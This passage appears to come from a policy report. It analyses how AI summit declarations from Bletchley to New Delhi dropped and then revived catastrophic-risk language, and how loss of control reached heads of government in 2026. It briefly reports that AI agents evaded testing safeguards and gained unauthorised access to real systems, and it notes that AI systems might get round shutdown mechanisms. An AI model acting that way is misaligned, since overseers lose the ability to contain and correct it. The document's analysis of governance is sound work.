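| "Risk" or "risks" | 18 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| "Safety" | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| "Innovation" or "innovative" | 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| "Inclusive" or "inclusivity" | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

The decline in the use of "risk" and "safety" is too steep to be an accident of drafting. Natorski, whose study ended in mid-2025, found that international texts on AI routinely pair its opportunities with its risks, but the New Delhi declaration leaves out the risks.

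The other rows show that word counts can be very misleading. The Bletchley text never uses the phrase "loss of control" but refers twice to "issues of control". The zero for inclusion in New Delhi is even more misleading, because the declaration's main theme was sharing AI's benefits, which it described with words such as "access" and "democratizing". Some uses of "safety" are only part of a name, such as "AI Safety Summit". The Bletchley text is also the longest of the four, which inflates its totals.

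The choice of document matters most for Seoul. In May 2024, the leaders did not use "catastrophic" or "severe", but their ministers used "severe" eight times the next day. Governments described extreme risk in more detail than before, but someone who counted only the leaders' words would conclude that it had disappeared from the summits.

### Companies or host governments?

If companies set the agenda, it should have changed when their demands changed. If hosts set it, it should have changed with the host and matched priorities the host had announced beforehand.

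Companies attended both the Bletchley summit, where governments warned of catastrophe, and the New Delhi summit, where governments did not mention risk. We would expect them to attend under either explanation, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and their presence is very weak evidence for either.

Some companies' demands changed, but not in step with the summits. Sam Altman proposed licensing for powerful models before a Senate committee in May 2023. In May 2025, three months after the Paris summit, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Dario Amodei, by contrast, called Paris a missed opportunity and wanted the next summit to pay more attention to AI's security risks. The New Delhi text would have looked very different if Anthropic had been able to set the agenda.

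The Paris signatories promised solutions "focusing on open AI models", which suited firms such as Meta, Hugging Face and France's Mistral that release models for others to download. This is the best evidence that companies influenced the declarations, but the host's own priorities could also explain it. The French government regards Mistral as a national champion, and in 2023 it argued for lighter European rules on general-purpose models, as Mistral wanted. A host's priorities may already include what its own companies have asked for, which makes the two influences hard to separate. The same problem arises in India, where the conglomerates Reliance and Adani pledged $110 billion and $100 billion for AI infrastructure around the time of the summit.

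The timing of the drafts suggests that the hosts shaped the agenda. The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows that European governments had the Paris text on 7 February, three days before the summit. The Council's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) shows that they received a revised New Delhi text eight days before the leaders met. Diplomats therefore did much of the work on the texts before the executives arrived. Companies could have lobbied the drafters earlier, but they could have done that without a summit.

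Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, told Nolan that people in New Delhi discussed loss of control and other dangers "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that these concerns did not reach the official outcome. Brakel is an advocate who wanted stronger language, so he may have noticed such conversations more than others did. Still, his account is a useful warning about Davos, because even at a meeting that ends in a declaration, urgent talk among well-connected people may have no effect on the text if the host has other plans.

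The host explanation is hard to separate from timing. Each new host also held its summit later, so a general shift in politics could have produced much the same pattern. Britain hosted the summit that warned of catastrophe, but after changing its government, it refused to sign the Paris text and renamed its institute. The United States signed in Seoul under President Biden and rejected the Paris text under President Trump. But the French priorities predate Trump's election in November 2024, so his return to office can't explain them.

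A third explanation is that texts get weaker as more governments have to agree to them. This probably had some effect in New Delhi, where the declaration had three times as many signatories as Bletchley's. But it doesn't explain why 28 countries, including rivals such as the United States and China, agreed to mention catastrophic harm in 2023, while ten friendly governments left it out of the leaders' declaration in Seoul.

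The host's priorities therefore remain the best explanation for what the declarations emphasise, although the politics of the time limited what a host could get others to sign. Companies had more influence over the voluntary commitments, which depended on their consent and, in Seoul, on policies that some of them had already written. Minutes or drafts showing that a company had changed the wording of a declaration would be good evidence that companies played a larger role in shaping the declarations.

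### Neglect or correction?

Critics think Paris and New Delhi abandoned the most important subject, extreme risk, just as it was becoming urgent. Transformer's *Leaked* (2025) published a draft of the Paris statement and contrasted its omission of extreme risk with forecasts from Amodei and Demis Hassabis that human-level AI could be only a few years away. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, complained in the same article that the draft ignored the security risks of superintelligent systems. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about loss of control, was more positive about New Delhi. He was glad that companies had made any commitments at all and hoped these commitments would lead to binding international agreements.

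Others saw the change as overdue. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, approvingly described New Delhi as a move from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits. A country with few data centres and little AI in its own languages is already being left out, and may see a model escaping human control as a distant problem. Only three African countries signed at Bletchley, compared with twelve in New Delhi. Paris also gave much more attention than the earlier summits to jobs and energy, which affect far more people today than frontier models do. The governments at Bletchley had mentioned employment only in passing.

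The later summits corrected a real gap, but they could have done so without dropping catastrophic risk. The Bletchley signatories had already written about the digital divide, bias, privacy and help for developing countries, so their agenda was less narrow than its critics suggest. The Seoul ministers covered severe risk, innovation and inclusivity in a single statement. Poorer countries also have a stake in preventing a catastrophe, since a disease engineered with AI would not stay in the country that developed the model, and many of them would be less able to cope with it than Britain or the United States.

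The testing institutes and the International AI Safety Report also continued without a mention in the Paris or New Delhi declarations, so dropping the subject from a declaration does less damage than it might seem. Losing the work on thresholds was probably more serious, because it needed governments to agree on what they would not tolerate, and scientists can't decide that for them.

### Geneva, June 2027

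Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The two priorities are using AI for prosperity and making sure that people use it safely and responsibly. The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to help shape the programme and bring in important guests. Neither the theme nor the priorities mention catastrophic risk, but BAKOM says it has left the framework open to new developments.

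In *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025), the Swiss Federal Council said it wants to host because doing so would let Switzerland help shape the debate on how people use and govern AI.

Companies are already involved in preparations for the Geneva summit. The business association digitalswitzerland, which produced the *AI Action Plan for Switzerland* (2025), is coordinating a Swiss contribution with BAKOM and Accenture. Accenture also works on the Forum's AI papers. If distinctive wording from the plan appears in the Geneva declaration, it will be much easier to trace than a conversation at Davos.

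ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) found that consultation participants were frustrated with summits that agree on principles and then don't carry them out. They asked for practical products such as audit templates and tools for small businesses. These would be useful to organisations adopting AI, but they would not replace the unfinished work on thresholds for frontier models.

The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). Emirati officials already help plan the Forum's expert meetings in Dubai.

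## How loss of control over AI reached heads of government in 2026

Governments left the word "risk" out of the New Delhi declaration in February 2026. Seven months later, 22 leaders and ministers wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Two days after that, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned the UN Security Council that people could lose control of AI.

Scientific advice, security incidents, personal contacts between leaders, AI companies and elite forums could all have contributed to this change. The incidents best explain why so many leaders acted in September. Personal contacts helped the group form quickly, and warnings from company heads made the danger harder to dismiss. There is no sign that leaders needed Davos, or any other elite forum, to take up the subject.

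| When in 2026 | What happened | Who organised or published it |
|---|---|---|
| January | Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis discuss loss of control at Davos | World Economic Forum |
| 17 June | Heads of AI companies join the G7 leaders for lunch at Évian | France |
| 1 July | Preliminary report on AI's capabilities and risks | UN scientific panel |
| 6 and 7 July | First Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva | United Nations |
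| Late July to September | Disclosures that AI agents had entered real systems during tests | AI developers |
| 21 September | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Norway and Finland |
| 23 September | Company heads brief the Security Council | France |
| 9 November | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | France |

The Security Council had discussed AI before. According to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), Britain held the first formal meeting on it in July 2023, the United States held the second in December 2024, and South Korea planned another for September 2025. Governments had also written about loss of control at Bletchley and Seoul. That subject later dropped out of the summit declarations, so its return among presidents and prime ministers needs explaining.

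### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July, warned chiefly that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel also described a dilemma for policymakers, who need scientific evidence to govern AI well but may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. This is especially awkward for loss of control, because clear evidence may come only from the event that governments want to prevent.

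Governments met in Geneva five days later for the first Global Dialogue, with the report as a common starting point. All 193 UN member states were invited. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the meeting as one of several large AI gatherings within about six weeks. Officials had many chances to hear about AI that summer, so it is hard to credit any one meeting with changing their minds.

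The panel's report easily passes the priority test, since it preceded the September call by nearly twelve weeks, but it does less well on tracing. The leaders wrote in September that AI development "could outpace our ability to manage emerging risks", which is close to the panel's warning. But they attributed this view to "leading scientists and executives" without naming the panel, and people had been expressing the same worry in similar words for years. Loss of control was also only one of many subjects in the report, which covered seven broad areas, including the economy, education, human rights and child safety.

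The main evidence against the panel on the difference test is that governments discussed its findings in July, but no group of leaders called for control until late September. But scientific advice often takes longer than that to have an effect. The panel may have made officials more willing to believe the incidents when they happened, which would be what Kingdon calls "softening up".

The panel also gave Yoshua Bengio, its co-chair, an official position from which to address the Security Council. He already chaired the International AI Safety Report, so the Council could easily have invited him anyway.

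### The summer's incidents and the September call

From late July, several leading developers disclosed that their AI agents had got into real outside systems during security tests. These incidents were focusing events in Kingdon's sense, though they fell well short of a catastrophe. The leaders who responded in September framed them as a problem of control. They could also reasonably be seen as a failure to set up the tests properly, which would call for better engineering and perhaps not for international rules.

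Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, started the September initiative. Its text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), begins with AI's benefits and then gives two reasons for acting: AI systems had recently evaded testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, and scientists and executives had issued warnings.

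The signatories made three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing", and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
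- UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

The third request is the most ambitious, although "explore" commits nobody to creating anything. It also revives part of the work on thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul but left out of the 2025 Paris statement. The first request, for mandatory testing, is oddly worded because it is addressed to companies, and only governments can make testing mandatory.

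On 21 September the call had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. By the next day, 21 countries and the Commission had signed, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States and China, where most frontier models come from, had not signed, nor had Britain, France, Japan or India.

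In Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026), *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*, a report for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, an interviewer asks Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what a call like this changes. He concedes that the question is fair, but says that governments have little choice but to use every diplomatic and political tool they have, because a few companies in a few countries control the leading research.

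The incidents pass the priority test and the leaders cite them, but the citation is only weak evidence that the incidents prompted the call, because anyone writing about AI safety in September would probably have mentioned them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leaders had a 90 percent chance of citing the incidents if the incidents prompted the call, and a 60 percent chance if they would have published much the same text anyway. The citation would then multiply the odds that the incidents prompted the call by only 1.5.

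The timing adds a little more evidence. No such call followed the G7 lunch in June or the Geneva meeting in July, but this one came within weeks of the disclosures. Late September also suits the other explanation, because leaders gather at the UN then and like to have something to announce. Put the chances of this timing at 70 percent if the incidents were necessary and 50 percent if they were not. Starting from even odds:

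posterior odds = 1 × (0.90 / 0.60) × (0.70 / 0.50) = 2.1

That is a probability of about 68 percent that the September call depended on the incidents. This evidence doesn't justify a much higher figure. The Finnish announcement of the call, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), gives as background recent warnings by scientists, experts and company heads, and the UN Secretary-General's view that uncontrolled AI is one of three existential risks facing humanity. It doesn't describe the incidents. The company heads may also have been reacting to the incidents, in which case the two explanations overlap.

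Almost every proposal from that autumn included shared incident reporting, an obvious response to AI systems getting into places they should not be. The G7's 2023 code of conduct had already asked developers to share information about incidents, so the solution existed before the problem became visible, as Kingdon would have predicted.

### How the coalition formed

The best account of how the leaders came together is *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, a Wall Street Journal report by Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026). Støre texted Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, to ask him to join. Støre told the reporters that Carney replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in."

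Around the same time, Carney met President Macron on Saint-Pierre-et-Miquelon, French islands off Newfoundland, and they discussed AI regulation. France was preparing the Security Council meeting. Carney has also proposed an international "technology stability" body to help set norms and limits. Støre, who spent a day with Carney in Ottawa that week, contrasted leaders willing to take responsibility with an American president who, as he heard it, cared only about beating China.

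These contacts explain the initiative's speed much better than they explain its subject. Carney agreed within ten minutes, so he had probably been thinking about the problem already. The text message passes the tracing test for Canada's signature because there is a direct account of the request and the reply, but it doesn't show how loss of control reached Carney's agenda.

Canada's reliance on American AI also gave Carney a reason to want cooperation, one that had little to do with catastrophe. In June, the Trump administration barred non-Americans from using Anthropic's most advanced models, citing an unspecified national security concern, and the company suspended them for everyone. Chan (2026), in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, reports that Carney took this as a sign that Canada needed to "build out and diversify". His government had just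 announced a plan to help middle powers develop an alternative to the biggest AI companies. Such a coalition can therefore attract governments that fear dependence on the United States as well as those that fear losing control of AI. The September call addresses both concerns, since it also warns against widening the gap in access to AI's benefits.

Davos is a possible earlier link, because Carney gave a speech there in January 2026 about cooperation between middle powers. But neither the September call nor the Finnish announcement mentions the meeting, and the Journal's account of the coalition begins with the text message and the island visit. The speech passes only the priority test. The call doesn't use the phrase "middle powers", and cooperation between like-minded governments is too common an idea to establish a link by itself. Even if the speech did help lead to the coalition, the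 Forum's role was to provide an audience for Carney's idea.

Silence in official documents is only weak evidence, though. *Prime Minister Carney meets with President of France Emmanuel Macron* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), the official account of the island meeting, reports that the two leaders agreed that leading AI nations must collaborate, building on their discussions at the G7. It doesn't mention regulation, which the Journal says they discussed. A government that can leave that subject out of its summary of a formal visit could also leave out a conversation in a Davos hotel.

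The difference test is harder for Davos to pass because heads of government can also telephone one another and meet at the G7, the UN, NATO and the European Union.

### Company heads at the G7 and the Security Council

The AI companies also had direct access to leaders. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Amodei of Anthropic and the heads of six smaller companies were due at the G7 lunch on 17 June. The host government's theme for the lunch was "safe, rapid and effective deployment". *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei and Hassabis used the closed meeting to propose an American-led alliance that would set rules for AI. President Trump was there, but nothing binding came of it.

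In September, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk publicly called on the industry to slow its most advanced work. Companies had also held private talks about creating a new safety body, according to International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026), which relayed another outlet's report. On 23 September, France used its month as Security Council president to bring Altman, Amodei, Bengio and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face before foreign ministers and ambassadors.

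*Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". Altman told the Council, "We could lose control of the future to AI." The meeting took place amid warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

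Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes their overlapping proposals. Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could align, monitor and secure them. He wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast incident reporting, and secure channels through which governments and operators of critical infrastructure could share warnings. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common standards for testing, and ways for states to assess frontier models and verify one another's claims.

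Bengio went further, naming catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as the main threats. He asked for a common definition of an AI incident and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. He also called for licensing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Licensing would let a regulator stop a model before release, which common standards alone would not do.

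The briefing can't have caused the September call, which came out two days before it. The executives' earlier warnings could have contributed, and the leaders say in their text that executives had influenced them. Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, told the Council that company heads were admitting that governments could not leave it to them to prevent disaster, and added, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." His remarks are evidence of why a minister took the warnings seriously, but he wanted international standards and had good reason to quote business leaders who agreed with him.

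Executives rarely ask for limits on their own products, which probably made these executives more persuasive. Their motives may be mixed, though. Rules that a large company can afford to follow may keep out smaller competitors, and warnings about a product's power can work as advertising. An American-led alliance, which Amodei and Hassabis had proposed in June, would also have given their home governments more say than a UN body would. Hassabis's company is based in London but American-owned.

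The leaders behind the September call chose the UN rather than that alliance. The companies therefore seem to have influenced whether leaders paid attention more than which venue those leaders preferred. Private lobbying could have affected the details, but the most visible company proposal of the summer isn't in the text.

Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but insisted that the situation required practical solutions (Aguirre 2026, *Statement*).

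### American opposition and China's position

The United States rejected international rules. On 22 September Trump praised AI as "superintelligence" and said his country would resist efforts to control it. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that concern about control was no reason to pause AI or "constrain it with new global governance structure". He offered allies a share in the benefits of American technology, much as he had in New Delhi.

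The administration sometimes treated the danger as real. Trump has called warnings of AI doom a hoax, but in September his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, talked with China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, about rogue AI agents and about non-state groups using AI for cyber or biological attacks. Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, reports that the United States planned to propose a system for warning China about serious AI incidents, though Trump had said days earlier that he did not want an AI safety deal with China.

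Bessent thought the companies should manage the risks themselves. When an interviewer asked him about executives who wanted regulation, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down." That is a fair challenge to anyone who warns about a race while competing in it. The usual answer, which Amodei and Hassabis had both given at Davos, is that a company that slows down alone will fall behind, and governments can solve this kind of problem by applying the same rule to everyone.

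Loss of control reached the American government's agenda as a subject for talks with its rival China, although the administration opposed the venue and remedies that other leaders preferred. This is a good reason to consider attention, framing, venue and adoption separately when judging who influenced the agenda. A study that considered only whether the United States signed would miss its talks with China, but the talks alone would make the two countries seem closer to agreeing on rules than they were.

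China's public position was much softer. 尚 and 谭's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026), a Chinese-language report for Xinhua, records that Ambassador Fu Cong called for international solidarity and for equal weight on development and security. China is also building up its proposed World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Fu's words are compatible with most of the September call, but China did not sign it, possibly because Beijing prefers institutions it has helped design to a text that Norway and Finland started. Russia agreed in the Council that people must keep control of AI, but said that each state should decide on its own controls and that any dialogue should be between governments.

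Britain wanted international standards but stayed out of the September call. Miliband promised to make AI central to the G20, a group of large economies, when Britain takes over the group's presidency in 2027. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he hoped to broker a global agreement. A government that wants to broker an agreement may prefer not to commit to someone else's proposal first.

### The Paris Call

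Macron convened about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, at the Élysée Palace and by video. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that six countries and ten companies signed the resulting declaration. The countries were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although Bessent took part in the discussion.

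The signatories of Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) agree on the need for predictable regulation, rigorous evaluation standards, and quick results on transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. They commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and testing methods. The companies also promise shutdown mechanisms and outside testing.

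The origins of the Paris Call are easier to trace than those of most declarations because it lists the earlier work it builds on: the G7's Hiroshima process, the Seoul company commitments, the G7 meeting at Évian, the Security Council briefing and the September call. Governments organised all five, and the list does not include Davos or any other elite forum.

The list of signatories supports the same conclusion. Five of the six countries had already signed the September call, and France was the only addition. Of the nine companies due at the Évian lunch, all but Google DeepMind's owner signed in Paris. The only other companies to sign were Microsoft and Hugging Face. This overlap would be very unlikely if the organisers had drawn up a new guest list in November. It passes the tracing test for the French government's own meetings, though it shows who took part and not who wrote the text.

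France also changed its emphasis. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Macron's government produced a statement about inclusion, jobs and the environment that left out extreme risk. In November 2026 Macron hosted a meeting on AI safety and security. He hosted both meetings, so the host's fixed preferences can't explain the difference. The incidents and the executives' warnings are better explanations, although France had already put "safe" deployment on the G7's programme in June, before the incidents became public. The summer's events probably sped up a change that was already under way.

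The Paris Peace Forum opened the same day and gave AI a prominent place on its programme, but there is no evidence that it proposed the Paris Call, drafted it or recruited the signatories. Macron hosted the meeting at his own palace. The shared date doesn't show that the idea came from the forum, just as Gavi's launch at Davos doesn't show that the idea for Gavi came from Davos. The date may have been convenient because many of the relevant people were already in the city or following events there.

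A separate declaration on child safety, presented at the Peace Forum the same week, should not count as part of the Paris Call because it concerns different harms. Its presentation at the forum is equally weak evidence that the forum shaped it.

The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call was too weak. The criticism is partly fair, because the signatories set no shared limits on risk. Companies can agree on how to measure a danger and still disagree about how much of it is acceptable. The promise of shutdown mechanisms is more concrete, but a mechanism only helps if a company is willing to use it in time and the AI system cannot get round it.

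The coalition had also become narrower. The September call had attracted 21 countries within a day, but only six signed in Paris. Google and Meta had both joined the Seoul commitments in 2024, but neither joined the Paris ones. However, governments and some of the main developers signed the same text in Paris, whereas at Seoul they had signed separate documents. If the signatories do the work, this may make it easier to develop common tests.

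No government had created the international institution that the September call proposed, and leaders still disagreed about where to negotiate one. Norway and Finland had suggested the UN, Britain was preparing to use the G20, and the United States preferred to deal with China directly. The second Global Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, with another report from the scientific panel. On 18 November, nine days after Canada signed the Paris Call, Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an 'enormous risk'* (2026) reported that Canada's prime minister still considered the lack of global AI governance dangerous.

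## Why forums might widen or narrow attention to catastrophic AI risk

Leaders took up loss of control over AI in 2026 without needing an elite forum. Forums could still affect how much time the subject gets and what leaders think anyone can do about it. They probably increase the number of conversations about catastrophic AI risk, but they are less likely to increase its share of the discussion about AI. They seldom steer that discussion towards binding limits.

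### Amount, share and remedies

A forum can spend more time on catastrophic AI risk while devoting a smaller share of its AI sessions to it. Suppose a hypothetical annual meeting goes from 20 sessions on AI to 60, and the sessions mainly about catastrophic risk go from 4 to 6. The number of sessions on catastrophic risk has risen by half, but their share of the AI sessions has fallen from 20 percent to 10 percent.

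Which number matters depends on the guest. A minister who already worries about catastrophe and looks up every session on it now has two more to attend. A minister with no particular interest, who picks five AI sessions at random, is less likely to hear about it. The chance that this minister attends at least one session on catastrophic risk is:

1 − (ways to choose 5 of the other AI sessions) / (ways to choose 5 of all the AI sessions)

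That chance falls from 72 percent to 42 percent. A forum is most useful when it reaches people who would not have sought out the subject, and for them share matters more than amount.

A third measure is whether the remedies discussed include binding limits or only voluntary ones. Binding limits include a licence to train or release a model, compulsory testing, and a legal duty for developers to stop at a set level of danger. Voluntary remedies include company frameworks and statements of principle. The difference matters because a company that holds back alone may fall behind its competitors, as Amodei and Hassabis both said at Davos. The experts surveyed for *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of European AI policy, strongly rejected relying mainly on industry self-regulation. One wrote that competition made it "wholly unsuitable".

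A meeting where nobody mentions binding limits on AI gives officials little help in designing them, even if it holds many sessions on catastrophic risk. Binding rules can still be bad, though, and voluntary incident reports could prevent accidents.

### What could widen attention

Forums give scientists access to leaders. This access plausibly matters more to less famous researchers than to Yoshua Bengio, who can reach governments without Davos. But there is no well-documented case of a less famous researcher changing a government's AI policy through Davos.

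Company heads can also use forums to warn people, as Amodei and Hassabis did in January 2026, but many people distrust them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development, critics see hypocrisy or marketing. People inside the companies, who work with unreleased models, see the danger as real. A warning at Davos therefore reliably increases attention, but it may not persuade a sceptical minister.

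Informal meetings between rivals could do more, because each company might accept a slower pace if the others did. Peter Piot found drug companies easier to deal with at Davos when their lawyers weren't in the room. But AI companies have made their main joint promises on frontier safety at meetings run by governments, such as the Seoul summit in 2024 and the meeting that produced the Paris Call in November 2026. Competition law may also restrict agreements between competitors to hold back a product, so companies could need a government's help anyway.

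Forums discuss long-term risks that a ministry might neglect before an election. The Forum's survey asks about risks over the next two years and the next ten, and AI ranks far higher on the ten-year list. But a minister who learns that AI is a danger for the 2030s may conclude that somebody else can deal with it.

### What could narrow it

Many of the Forum's partner companies sell AI or advice on using it. This is the best-supported reason to expect the Forum to narrow attention to catastrophic risk, because companies supply most of its income and its AI alliance, since renamed, has devoted more of its visible work to AI adoption. The companies don't have to ask for this focus, because staff who need sponsors will find more of them for a report on productivity than for one on catastrophic risk.

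Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and IBM founded the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, in 2016. It is a useful comparison because its membership is less corporate. *Regulating Reality* (Leibowicz, 2025) reports that most of its more than 120 partners are civil society organisations, which pay no dues, while companies make charitable donations. Some critics still think it is too close to industry. The Partnership has no legal power, so its guidance on AI-generated images and video is voluntary. Leibowicz worked on the projects she studied, so she may see them favourably. Still, the example suggests that inviting more campaigners would not by itself move a forum towards binding limits, because its members would have to agree to ask governments for them.

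Consensus is hard to reach on controversial subjects, which may be why the Presidio Recommendations left out loss of control. They still suggested independent review of models, so consensus doesn't rule out all strong remedies. People who disagree about the danger can sometimes agree on a remedy if they don't have to state its purpose.

Broad programmes leave less attention for any single issue. As AI spreads into health, energy and finance, it comes up in sessions on each of those fields, so catastrophic risk would need many more sessions to keep its share. Catastrophic risk accounted for only a few percent of the 2025 sessions that Digital Watch followed, though a prominent session can partly compensate for low numbers.

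Groups absent from a forum can't object to its agenda, but it is unclear whether including them would increase attention to catastrophic risk. Safety campaigners would ask for more, while some people from poorer countries would ask for less. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, an article on AI harms in the global South, accepts that existential risks deserve some attention but questions why wealthy countries treat them as the most important. It argues that misinformation of the kind already seen in Kenya would have much more significant consequences in the global South. A fairer guest list at Davos might therefore reduce the share of time spent on catastrophic risk, though there would still be good reasons to want one.

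### Research on company influence

Researchers who study company influence often ask whether it amounts to regulatory capture. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) use the term only when industry influence produces a policy that goes against the public interest. By this definition, a company that persuades a minister to adopt a good policy has not engaged in regulatory capture.

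In January and February 2024, the researchers held 17 interviews about American AI policy with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and other civil society groups. They did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. Agenda-setting came up as a channel of influence in 15 interviews, more than any other. Advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in 10, and information management in 9.

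Several of the methods they described would be familiar at Davos. Companies meet officials at dinners and in private, and hold workshops where they frame which harms matter most. One expert described speaking invitations as a kind of gift that falls below the thresholds in ethics rules. Another thought politicians wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO". A forum can provide all of these, but a large company can easily arrange most of them itself. According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, industry had hired 85 percent of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023.

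Most of the experts feared that companies would get weak rules or none. They described companies arguing that regulation would let China win, or moving discussions onto technical details where officials were at a disadvantage. But most did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

One of their examples suggests that company influence can also widen attention to catastrophic risk. Some experts worried that voluntary safety policies, such as the one Anthropic published in 2023, were setting the agenda for regulation. About three months after the interviews, sixteen companies promised in Seoul to publish frameworks of this kind. If Anthropic's policy helped bring about those promises, the company increased attention to catastrophic risk while also helping to make voluntary measures the standard remedy.

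The study records what informed people believed, which is weaker than evidence of what companies achieved. The interviewer also showed them a table of possible channels, including agenda-setting, which may have prompted some answers.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, sorted methods of influence into 27 types and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. Seventy-five were Reuters articles published around the summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris and the final negotiations on the European Union's AI Act. The researchers had collected the other 25 themselves. The most common argument against rules, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15 and appeals to competitiveness in 12. Articles from around the Paris summit contained about three methods each, up from about two in the earlier periods.

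The totals depend heavily on how the researchers chose and read the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles they had collected but 3 percent of those from Reuters. Two people read each article independently. At first they chose exactly the same methods for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35, and they settled the differences by discussion. Birhane and colleagues also say their results can't show whether any method changed a rule, so the study is better evidence of which arguments companies and governments use than of how well they work.

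Company influence looks different where participants must argue in writing. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on AI that organisations and individuals sent to US agencies. In comments of equal length, civil society groups cited about 2.3 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities about 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate of businesses. This is evidence against the idea that companies win by overwhelming regulators with research, at least in public comments.

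Being cited is not the same as having influence, though, and Tran and colleagues note that companies have big advantages in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. Their result may even be a reason to worry more about private meetings. A university can answer a company's public claim with evidence that anyone can check, but it may never learn of a claim made at a closed lunch in Davos.

People also disagree about whether companies want regulation to keep out competitors. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who hurry to regulate AI will depend on the dominant companies for expertise and risk writing rules that suit those companies. But *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which also opposes a central regulator, says that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. Only three of the interviews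 by Wei and colleagues touched on the subject. In one, an economist said that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model already cost billions of dollars. When a company head calls for licensing at Davos, it still matters which competitors could afford the licence. But on this evidence, the more common danger is that companies ask for too little regulation.

### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms?

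Critics of the catastrophic framing often say that it draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to that editorial, argues that it should take little evidence to justify investigating an enormous risk. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, take long-term risks seriously but think that superintelligence gets too much attention while existing models already need governing.

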